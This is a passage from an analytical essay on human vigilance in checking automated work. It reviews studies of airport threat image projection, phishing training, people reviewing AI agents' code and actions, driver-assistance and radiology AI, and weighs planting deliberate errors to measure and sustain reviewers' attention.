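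Time of day seems to matter less. *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,437 screeners at an airport that showed one fake threat for every 50 bags. Hit rates did not differ significantly between night shifts and ordinary morning shifts, although at night screeners sent slightly more harmless bags for searching.

None of these studies can show whether TIP kept detection higher than it would otherwise have been, because they used TIP to measure detection, and an airport that switches TIP off loses that measurement. The hit rate is also based on the fake threats, and a screener can stay good at finding those without getting better at finding anything else.

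### The missing experiment

In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) planned trials of TIP for the FAA at the San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila airports. The trials were meant to test whether TIP improved and maintained the detection of bombs, and they included a pilot test of what happened when screeners saw fewer fake threats. Cormier and Fobes expected TIP to work because people tend to retain a skill better when they spread out their practice, and because they thought unpredictable fakes would be more effective than regular ones.

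Four years later, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) described a plan to compare how well screeners detected real and fake threats. The comparison would have shown how realistic the fakes were, but not whether practising on them improves detection of real threats.

No published study seems to compare detection of real threats with and without TIP, but claims that it works are common. The US Transportation Security Administration says on its page *Threat Image Projection* that the fakes keep officers "focused and attentive". Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, call TIP highly effective at improving vigilance and detection, but their paper is about how to insert threats into three-dimensional scans. The 2025 study of image faults also assumes this improvement.

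In Britain, QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists greater motivation and vigilance among the benefits. QinetiQ has supported the country's TIP programme for over twenty years, so it has an interest in TIP appearing effective. Buser and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Cutler and Paddock, who worked at QinetiQ, to describe how TIP is meant to address rare threats and motivation. An airport would need a comparison group to know whether it had achieved those aims.

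The obvious experiment would switch TIP off for a random half of the screeners and give everyone covert tests. This would be hard, partly because many countries require TIP. Researchers would also need about 640 covert tests with TIP and 640 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 79% to 85%. That is slightly more than the European study had from four years of testing.

The researchers would also have to count false alarms, which is difficult at a checkpoint. Many bags that screeners reject contain a water bottle or laptop that the passenger should have taken out, and the European airport's TIP system did not separate these from false alarms.

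### What covert tests have found

Most covert-test results are secret, but many of those made public are bad. Police Magazine (2007) reported on tests from the previous year in Los Angeles and Chicago, in which undercover agents carried fake bombs or bomb parts. Schneier, in *Airport Screeners Still Aren't Any Good*, quotes a press report about Newark. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* gives the result of a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security.

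| Tests | Number of tests | Share of items found |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2006 | 70 | 25% |
| Chicago O'Hare, 2006 | 75 | 40% |
| Newark | 22 | 9% |
| Homeland Security, 2015 | Not given | 5% |
| European airport, 2015–2019 | 1,184 | 79% |

The FAA had planned to have TIP at 454 US airports by the end of 2002, so screeners at these checkpoints probably saw fake threats routinely. If so, TIP did not prevent very poor results. It might still have helped, since nobody knows how the same screeners would have done without it.

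The table also can't show that European screeners are better, because covert tests vary widely in difficulty. At the European airport, the odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest, so a screener with a 90% chance of passing one of the easiest tests would have about a 52% chance of passing one of the hardest. Some of the Newark agents had taped items under their clothes or hidden them beneath a bandage, where a bag X-ray wouldn't reveal them. Bad results are also more likely to reach the newspapers.

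Covert tests are also planted errors, and they are much more realistic than TIP images. According to TSA's *Covert Testing*, agents reveal the test afterwards and discuss the result with the officers. After the 2006 results, the agency began running covert tests every day at every US airport and retraining the screeners who missed bomb parts. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests because screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake. That assumption would be dangerous because the same message appears when the threat is real.

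Individual screeners rarely face a covert test, however. In the European study, each screener had an average of about 2.5 covert tests at the X-ray machine over the four years, but saw hundreds of fake threat images every six months. If the effect of a planted error fades within days, covert tests are far too infrequent to keep anyone alert. Expecting a test might still help screeners stay alert, but the studies of TIP and covert tests did not measure that.

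### Fake phishing emails

Many employers send their employees fake *phishing* emails, which imitate the messages that criminals use to steal passwords. In *embedded training*, anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining which warning signs they missed. As in TIP, people learn that they missed a fake threat, but researchers have tested embedded training against groups of employees who got no training.

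In an early study, *School of Phish* (2009), Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues sent fake phishing emails to 515 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University. Those who received training were less likely to give information to a fake website, and the benefit lasted at least 28 days. They were no less willing to click on links in genuine emails, which suggests that they had become better at telling fake emails from genuine ones, not just more suspicious.

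Larger trials with ordinary employees have been much less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Embedded training did not make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them more likely to fall for it.

In the largest of these trials, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

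The wording of the email mattered far more. Under 2% of employees clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. A click rate therefore depends on the email at least as much as on the employee, just as a TIP score also depends on the bag.

About three quarters of people spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it immediately. Those who completed an interactive lesson were less likely to fall for later emails, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with. The volunteers at Carnegie Mellon had signed up for a study, which could explain why training helped them more.

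The hospital trial sent ten emails in eight months, or one every three or four weeks. If a click made people careful for only a few days, the trial would have missed most of the effect. It does show that, at that spacing, being caught by one email did little to protect people from the next.

Screeners have stronger reasons to learn from a miss than hospital staff do. Finding threats is their job, they see several fakes on a typical working day, and too many misses can send them back to training. Hospital staff are trying to get through their email and can simply close the training page. TIP could therefore work better than embedded phishing training, but airports shouldn't assume that it does. Employers also had good reasons to expect embedded training to work, and in the two largest trials it made little difference or possibly did harm.

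## What happens when people check the work of current AI systems?

An AI agent's own failures are unscheduled, unlike the fake weapons that airports put on the screen. In an experiment that closely matches the engineer's situation, Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether such a failure helps people catch a silent error later.

### A failed check and a silent error

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote a function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent before handing it in. The code also had to pass automatic checks, described in the instructions as covering only basic functionality.

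In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem, for instance that the function returned nothing. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent error. For example, one billing function did not subtract refunds from a customer's total.

Participants did two rounds of three tasks, with one task of each kind in each round. Half of them encountered the silent error before that round's visible failure, and they found and fixed 38.9% of the silent errors. The other half encountered it after the visible failure and fixed 40%, which suggests that seeing the agent fail made no difference.

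This comparison could easily hide a lasting benefit, though. Everyone did the second round in the same order as the first, and by then they had all seen a visible failure, so half of the results counted as "before" a failure also came after one. If a failure had made people more careful for the rest of the session, both figures would have risen.

The researchers counted a silent error as caught only if the participant also fixed it, so suspicion alone didn't count. Someone who distrusted all of the agent's code would still have had to work out that refunds were the problem. However, the paper doesn't report how often people needlessly reworked correct code, so we can't tell whether the failures also made them waste time.

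### One correct task later

Dissanayake and colleagues then looked at how soon the silent error followed the failure.

| When the silent error came | Participants | Silent errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before that round's visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Immediately after it | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After it, with one correct task in between | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

They suggest that a visible failure makes people check properly for a moment, and that a single success undoes the effect. If the delay made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the last two rows would arise by chance about 4.6% of the time (p = 0.046).

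Six people produced all eleven results in the bottom row. If they had fixed one more error, a simpler test the researchers also ran would not have been significant. The researchers had expected the effect to be strongest on the next task, but the main comparison had already shown nothing when they looked at the delay, and they call the finding suggestive. Dividing up the data in several ways makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

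The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed the billing error 75% of the time, but fixed a scheduling function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes only 8% of the time. Only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups being compared. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average (p = 0.020), but each average came from only about a dozen people, including some in those groups.

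Also, if the benefit of seeing a failure simply wore off, people should return to about 39%, where they started, but they fell to 9%. Most of the contrast comes from that low figure, and the rise from 39% to 50% is well within the range of chance. Perhaps a correct result right after a failure reassures people so much that they check less than they did before, but bad luck or harder tasks would explain the 9% just as well.

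(The last two rows add up to 13 fixes, whereas 40% of 35 is 14. The p-value of the simpler test, 0.023, matches 13 of 24, so the missing fix probably belongs in the middle row, where it would change little.)

The table leaves out some of the experiment's evidence on this point. Because the order of the tasks repeated, about twelve people in the top row met a silent error at or near the start of their second round, with only one correct task between it and a visible failure. If one success cancels the benefit of a visible failure, they should have done badly too. The paper does not report their results separately. Those results would also need cautious interpretation, because these people had received feedback between the visible failure and the silent error.

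### Practice, or learning about a miss?

People improved much more between the rounds than they did after a visible failure. They fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed, so the 26 people who had handed in a silent error learned that they had missed it.

We can work out from the paper's totals how the people who missed the first silent error did in the second round. Of the 25 whose second result is known, 12 fixed the next silent error (48%), compared with six of the ten who had fixed the first (60%). If nothing had changed between the rounds, those who missed the first error would probably have fixed the second at most 28% of the time, so they seem to have improved a lot.

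But by the second round, everyone had also practised with the software, the agent and the style of task. All of them had seen the first-round results, so no comparison group had only practised. One participant said that learning of a failed task suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful in an experiment where a third of the tasks contain a silent error, but an engineer whose agent makes a silent error in one of every hundred changes would spend much more time looking for errors that aren't there. Showing the first-round results to a random half of the participants would separate the effect of practice from that of feedback.

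Whatever caused the improvement, people recognised silent errors more often, with the rate rising from 31% in the first round to 54% in the second. They did not check more often. In both rounds, they did something beyond the compulsory checks on about 92% of the tasks with silent errors.

### How a check misses the error

Dissanayake's group traced each of the 71 attempts at a task with a silent error to see where it went wrong:

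| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed the error by another route, which brings the total to 28.

The largest loss came between the first two stages. Many people reran the example supplied with the task or told the agent to check its own code, but neither would reliably expose the refund problem. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose it either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total wasn't zero. Five people produced evidence of the problem in their task but didn't see what it meant, like the students in the life-support task who opened the right readings and didn't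 take them in.

A failed check gives people a reason to look again, but no indication that they should try a refund. This may be why the visible failures had so little effect. The errors that caused them were also much cruder than the silent ones.

People who missed an error rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the error, and seeing their first-round results didn't change that. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. These ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally gave higher ratings did not necessarily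 check more.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. On the tasks where they fixed the error, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably predict who would miss an error.

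More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If an overseer doesn't know enough to recognise an error, a visible failure can make them worry about the code without making them able to judge it.

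### A clearer display

If people don't know what to check, showing them might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a web browser for its user. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the agent's existing display, a long list of its actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

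In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The rate for the third kind, which linked to the evidence, fell in between. The tasks differed between summaries, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

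The researchers then built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. In the third study, each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows of this table:

| | Old display | New display |
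|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people found the same number of errors, apparently faster, but were more confident about the ones they missed. With only twelve people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero.

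The extra confidence may have come from the tick marks. The researchers prepared the new display by hand from the agent's own record, so it showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. An engineer who returns to the agent's summary after a failed test could be misled in the same way, since the summary may list every requirement as complete without mentioning the customer who pays twice.

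None of these twelve-person studies tested the effect of an earlier failure, but they suggest that getting people to check again may help little if the material they check repeats the agent's mistake.

### Cars that hand back control

Research on driver assistance comes closer to testing whether visible failures prepare people for silent ones. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people drive a simulated city commute five times over 9 to 13 days. The car steered and controlled its speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road.

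In one study, the system handled ordinary traffic without trouble. In the other, it sometimes reached a limit, sounded an alert for the driver to take over, and switched off four seconds later. Drivers in both studies also faced a silent failure, in which the car did not respond properly to the traffic, gave no warning, and still showed the system as active.

Nkusi and colleagues thought the announced limits might either remind drivers that the system was fallible or teach them to wait for an alert. They conclude that the limits kept drivers watching and improved their interventions. This is some of the best recent evidence that visible failures can help people deal with silent ones.

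The comparison is limited as evidence about the engineer. It draws on two separate studies, whose drivers may have differed in other ways. The researchers also call the number of critical responses to the silent failures alarming, even though the car warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds. A driver who looks up can often see the danger, but an engineer who opens a file seldom can.

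A failure's effect on attention can also be very brief. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people drive on a simulated motorway with a more capable system, which allowed them to watch videos. On the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the failure started and less as soon as it ended. Their trust also fell at once, then recovered fully over time.

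In the life-support experiment with 88 students, extra checking outlasted the loss of trust. Among Ebinger and colleagues' drivers, the extra attention disappeared before trust recovered. This may be partly because the drivers had a video to return to and the system officially let them watch it, while the students could check with a few clicks. Drivers in Nkusi's studies, by contrast, were responsible for monitoring the road throughout. Ebinger and colleagues measured how people responded to a failure nobody could miss, so their results don't show whether the drivers would have caught a silent failure afterwards.

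### Wrong advice in mammograms

The closest experiment in radiology varied whether the AI's advice was right, but not whether readers had seen it fail. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

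| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

After the first ten images, the advice was wrong 30% of the time, probably far more often than an engineer's coding agent would be. Yet when the advice was wrong, even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right. Frequent errors evidently don't protect people who fail to notice them. Readers who did notice an error might have read the next image more carefully, but we can't tell because the figures pool all twelve wrong suggestions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that trust collapsed in other healthcare studies after an AI made errors, but this is evidence about trust rather than about how well people detect errors.

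### Approvals over weeks and months

The engineer's checking declined over two months, but an experiment lasts only a few hours or days. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public software projects during 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines became less frequent.

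These reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' code at first and 41.7% by July. They were not simply becoming more lenient, because approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That is weak evidence, since reviewers would also have had less to comment on if the agents' code had improved. Checking less is also reasonable if errors have become rarer. The companies behind the agents updated them during the year, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. They did find that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts somewhat against better code as the whole explanation.

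In the study, approval rose steadily even though reviewers kept seeing work they considered unsatisfactory. At the end, they were still requesting changes in about one review in eighteen. Approval might have risen even faster without those cases. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the changes waited longer in a queue rather than because reviewers spent that much longer reading them.

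Agents also ask for permission while they work, for example to run a command or delete a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also tested whether people would catch a dangerous command.

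In that test, 1,053 paid testers worked in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through the session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users reject 3% of all requests, so by that stage testers may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

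The decline may not be entirely due to habit. Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been the fastest clickers. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review such requests badly. Even so, the 13.6% refusal rate for obviously dangerous commands is so low that a fairer test could find a much higher rate that would still be worrying.

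Someone who repeatedly approves an agent's requests may not have decided to trust it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because fatigue may explain them. A failure might make someone who approves requests out of habit pay attention, but it won't reduce the number of requests they have to review.

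People can also let an AI system act without approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data in which new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users do this more often, but they don't step in much more often to compensate. They may have learned which tasks are safe to delegate, or they may just have stopped checking, and the approval settings don't show which.

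### What people say they do

Survey results are more reassuring. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing it with other sources, such as websites found through a search engine.

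Some survey respondents said they checked AI's work because they had seen it make mistakes, including citing things that didn't exist. Others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust it. Both accounts are consistent with people learning from experience, but we can't tell from the survey how long the first group stayed careful or whether their checks found anything. The respondents were also members of the general public, many of whom use AI for entertainment, so their answers are weak evidence of how professionals review code.

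Eleven percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they already knew. This habit saves time and will catch an absurd answer, but a reviewer who relies on it would approve the double charge.

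## What would planted errors in AI review have to get right?

An agent's own failures give the engineer little practice at finding silent errors, so the team lead might plant some. Someone writes faulty changes that look like the agent's work and mixes them into the engineer's queue. The software records whether the engineer objects, then reveals the planted error and removes it before anyone uses the code. Airports routinely do this with pictures of guns, but most of the steps are harder with code or a letter to a patient.

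### Who has proposed it, and who has tried it

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, recommended simulated anomalies. Its example was threat image projection, which shows screeners fake threats. The EDPS assumes that this keeps them vigilant, which remains unproven. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests planting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly people respond, but only where this harms neither their performance nor the people affected by the decisions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls a similar procedure "mystery shopping" in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists mystery shopping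 as an option in *Human review*.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that planted errors in routine review of AI work and measured whether reviewers then caught more real ones. Researchers have mostly used faulty outputs for one-off tests. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*), yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so rarity can't be the main reason doctors missed the errors.

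### Making realistic errors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes one of the more careful methods for planting errors. The researchers needed faulty code to train and test AI reviewers, so they paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also ran an AI reviewer on the code and checked that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. A software team could use a similar filter, because an error that its automatic tests always catch gives engineers no practice at finding errors the tests miss.

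Planted errors can easily be too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to compare AI systems that review research. The first set was too basic to show differences between the systems. To make good errors, Litvak had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 of the 100, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

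The double charge is also an omission. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may also be particularly hard for people to spot.

Colleagues might not be the best people to invent errors. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that bugs in AI-written code generally differ from those people make. The exceptions were misread requirements and missing corner cases (unusual situations the code doesn't handle). These were also harder to diagnose. The double charge is a missing corner case, so a colleague could probably write a realistic version of it. However, the study examined early models, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

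An AI can also produce the planted errors. In *Beyond the Chat* (2023), researchers told a model to include subtle factual errors in about half of its suggested edits, and gave it real errors from an earlier study as examples. A team could use errors that its own reviewers missed as examples, after changing the details so that nobody recognises them. It would need to update the examples when it updates the agent, because the new version may make different errors.

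### Getting the errors out again

The fake guns used to test airport screeners appear only in the X-ray image, but a planted bug is working code that could charge real customers twice if it isn't removed. One safe arrangement is to give the engineer a faulty copy and keep the correct version elsewhere. Whatever the engineer decides, the software should block the faulty copy from release and quickly replace it with the correct version, before a colleague or the agent builds on it. Someone should also check that the number of errors removed equals the number planted.

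A team can plant a dangerous request, such as an agent asking permission to delete a file, only if it can stop the command after the engineer approves it. For decisions about people, planting the error in an invented applicant's file avoids delaying a real applicant.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority also describes a method that needs no invented errors. When an algorithm selects people for further review, the organisation can add some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. Assessors then can't assume that everyone on the list belongs there. However, this subjects some people to a review for no reason.

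### How many errors would it take?

Suppose 10 of an AI's 10,000 outputs contain real errors. Reviewers who caught every error would find one in 0.1% of outputs. Adding 200 outputs with planted errors would raise that rate to about 2.1% (210 of 10,200), with 20 planted errors for every real one.

This rate is within the usual range at airports but low by laboratory standards. The lowest rate that helped in the letter searches was one in twenty. Matching that would take about 530 planted errors of one kind. Matching it for each of five kinds would take about 3,300, or a quarter of everything the reviewer reads.

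At twenty changes a day, the engineer would take about two years to review 10,000 changes. One of the 200 planted errors would appear about twice a week, or once every fifty changes. If the benefit fades as quickly as it seemed to in the laboratory, the engineer might lose most of it before the next planted error.

But even a small benefit could be worth having, because 200 extra reviews add only 2% to the work. Suppose planting errors raises the share of real errors caught from 60% to 75%, so the reviewer catches 1.5 more of the 10. A second person who reviewed everything and caught 60% of what the first missed would find 2.4 more, but would need 10,000 extra reviews. Planting would match the second reviewer's gain per extra review if it raised the catch rate by just half a percentage point. This comparison leaves out the work of making and removing the planted errors, and the 15-point improvement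 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the benefit in AI review.

### What the catch rate shows

If the engineer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. At two planted errors a week, collecting 50 results takes about six months. The catch rate for a single kind of error is even less certain because it is based on fewer results. Catching 8 out of 10, for example, gives an interval of about 49% to 94%.

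The EDPS checklist suggests the error detection rate as one measure of oversight. When real errors are this rare, that rate is hard to estimate without planting some. The team also has to record needless objections, as with any hit rate.

Software testers also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called *error seeding*:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

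If the engineer catches 80% of the planted errors and finds 12 real ones, the estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real errors, so the engineer has probably missed about three. The confidence interval for the catch rate puts the total between about 14 and 18, and the full range is wider because chance also affects how many real errors the engineer finds. Even a rough estimate is useful, because people who check little tend to underestimate how often the AI is wrong.

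The formula assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Suppose the engineer catches 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones. If the engineer finds 12 real errors, there are probably about 30 in total, so about 18 were missed. The formula gives an estimate of three.

Litvak's first errors were too easy, and we don't know how well even the final set matches the errors in real papers. McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs, by contrast, were harder for people to catch than a set of natural ones. But somebody had already caught every bug in the natural set, and the bugs that nobody had caught might be harder than any the contractors planted.

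It helps to estimate each kind of error separately. Suppose the 50 planted errors were 25 crashes and 25 missing corner cases, and the engineer caught all the crashes but only 15 of the corner cases. If the 12 real errors found were 2 crashes and 10 corner cases, the estimated total of real errors becomes 2 + 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 19. Litvak suggests a similar correction for research papers, but notes that it fails for errors no system can catch. If reviewers find no real or planted errors of some kind, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate for that kind.

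### Costs and objections

The time the extra reviews take depends on the work. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, so 200 extra reviews at that pace would take 15 hours. OpenAI's contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code, which would bring the total to about 167 hours. Greater suspicion also takes time. If the engineer wrongly objects to one more sound change in every hundred, that adds about 100 objections over 10,000 changes, or 25 hours at fifteen minutes each.

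Planted errors could also escape into use. An engineer who catches 75% of the 200 planted errors will approve the other 50. If the software fails to remove 1% of those, an average of half an error gets through. If planted and real errors are equally harmful, that cancels a third of the assumed benefit of 1.5 extra catches, and a 3% failure rate cancels roughly all of it. A team that can't make removal very reliable should keep planted errors in a separate practice queue, even though the engineer will then know to expect them.

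Reviewers may look for signs of tampering instead of errors. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell whether code contained a planted bug, and larger models did better. The larger models might have learned to recognise signs of editing, or they might have been better at finding bugs. A more useful test would show reviewers a mixture of planted and real errors and ask which were planted. If reviewers could tell, the planted errors would need to be more realistic.

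People may also resent being tested. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly. It cites Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. Planted errors could encourage people to object more, but only if they don't expect to be punished for objecting when the AI is right.

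Telling reviewers in advance that the team plants errors, and using misses for training instead of discipline, should reduce the resentment. But if misses have no consequences, reviewers may ignore them, just as many hospital staff closed the page explaining a fake phishing email. A bonus for each planted error caught could avoid both problems, as long as the team also watched for needless objections.

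The objection I find hardest to answer is false comfort, since a high catch rate for planted crashes says almost nothing about double charges.

The team can report a separate rate for each kind of error, list the kinds it has never planted, and add new kinds whenever it discovers that reviewers missed a real error. These steps don't cover kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

### Alternatives that don't rely on surprise

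Reviewers can maintain their skills by regularly doing some of the work without the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this to pilots flying without autopilot, and argues that people lose the skills they need for oversight when the AI does all the work. But working without the AI doesn't train people to find a fault in finished work that looks right, and it can be expensive. On the earlier figures, writing 200 changes by hand at $100 each costs $20,000, while checking 200 planted errors at $2 each costs $400.

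*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's, which takes less work than planting errors. This suits a diagnosis or a loan application better than code, because the engineer would have to write their own version first. But the engineer could list what might go wrong with a payment before opening the function, and might then think of the customer who retries the payment.

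Shorter shifts and lighter workloads have better evidence, from airport screeners and the flight simulator. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight. Neither change makes errors more common, and rest won't help an engineer who has decided that reading the code isn't worth the time.

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, especially if neither sees the other's verdict. Two independent reviewers also make it possible to estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Suppose the first finds eight real errors and the second finds six, and four of these are the same. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's eight, so the second reviewer's six are probably about half of the total, which gives an estimate of 12. Together the reviewers found 10, so about two remain. If both tend to miss the same errors, the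 true number is higher.

Auditing a sample of approved work takes less work but reveals little when errors are rare. If a reviewer misses four errors in 10,000 outputs, a random 10% sample will contain none of them about two thirds of the time.

Automated checks don't tire, and once a team knows about the double charge, it can write a test that catches the error every time. AI reviewers can look for less familiar errors. In OpenAI's study, they caught more planted bugs than the human contractors but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with an AI reviewer caught about as many bugs as the AI alone, with fewer false reports. In Litvak's test, the system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

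A team should probably start with manageable workloads and automated checks, since both are useful even if surprise doesn't make reviewers more vigilant. Planted errors are easier to justify as a way to measure what reviewers miss than as a way to keep them alert.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which it calls automation bias. It does not explicitly require planted errors. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the awareness requirement into practical questions, such as whether the interface offers alternative outputs and whether overseers know how automation bias could harm applicants.

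Making overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much on its own, since warnings did little in the life-support and road-hazard experiments. Even if its overseers were fully aware of the bias, an employer might still not know how many errors they catch.

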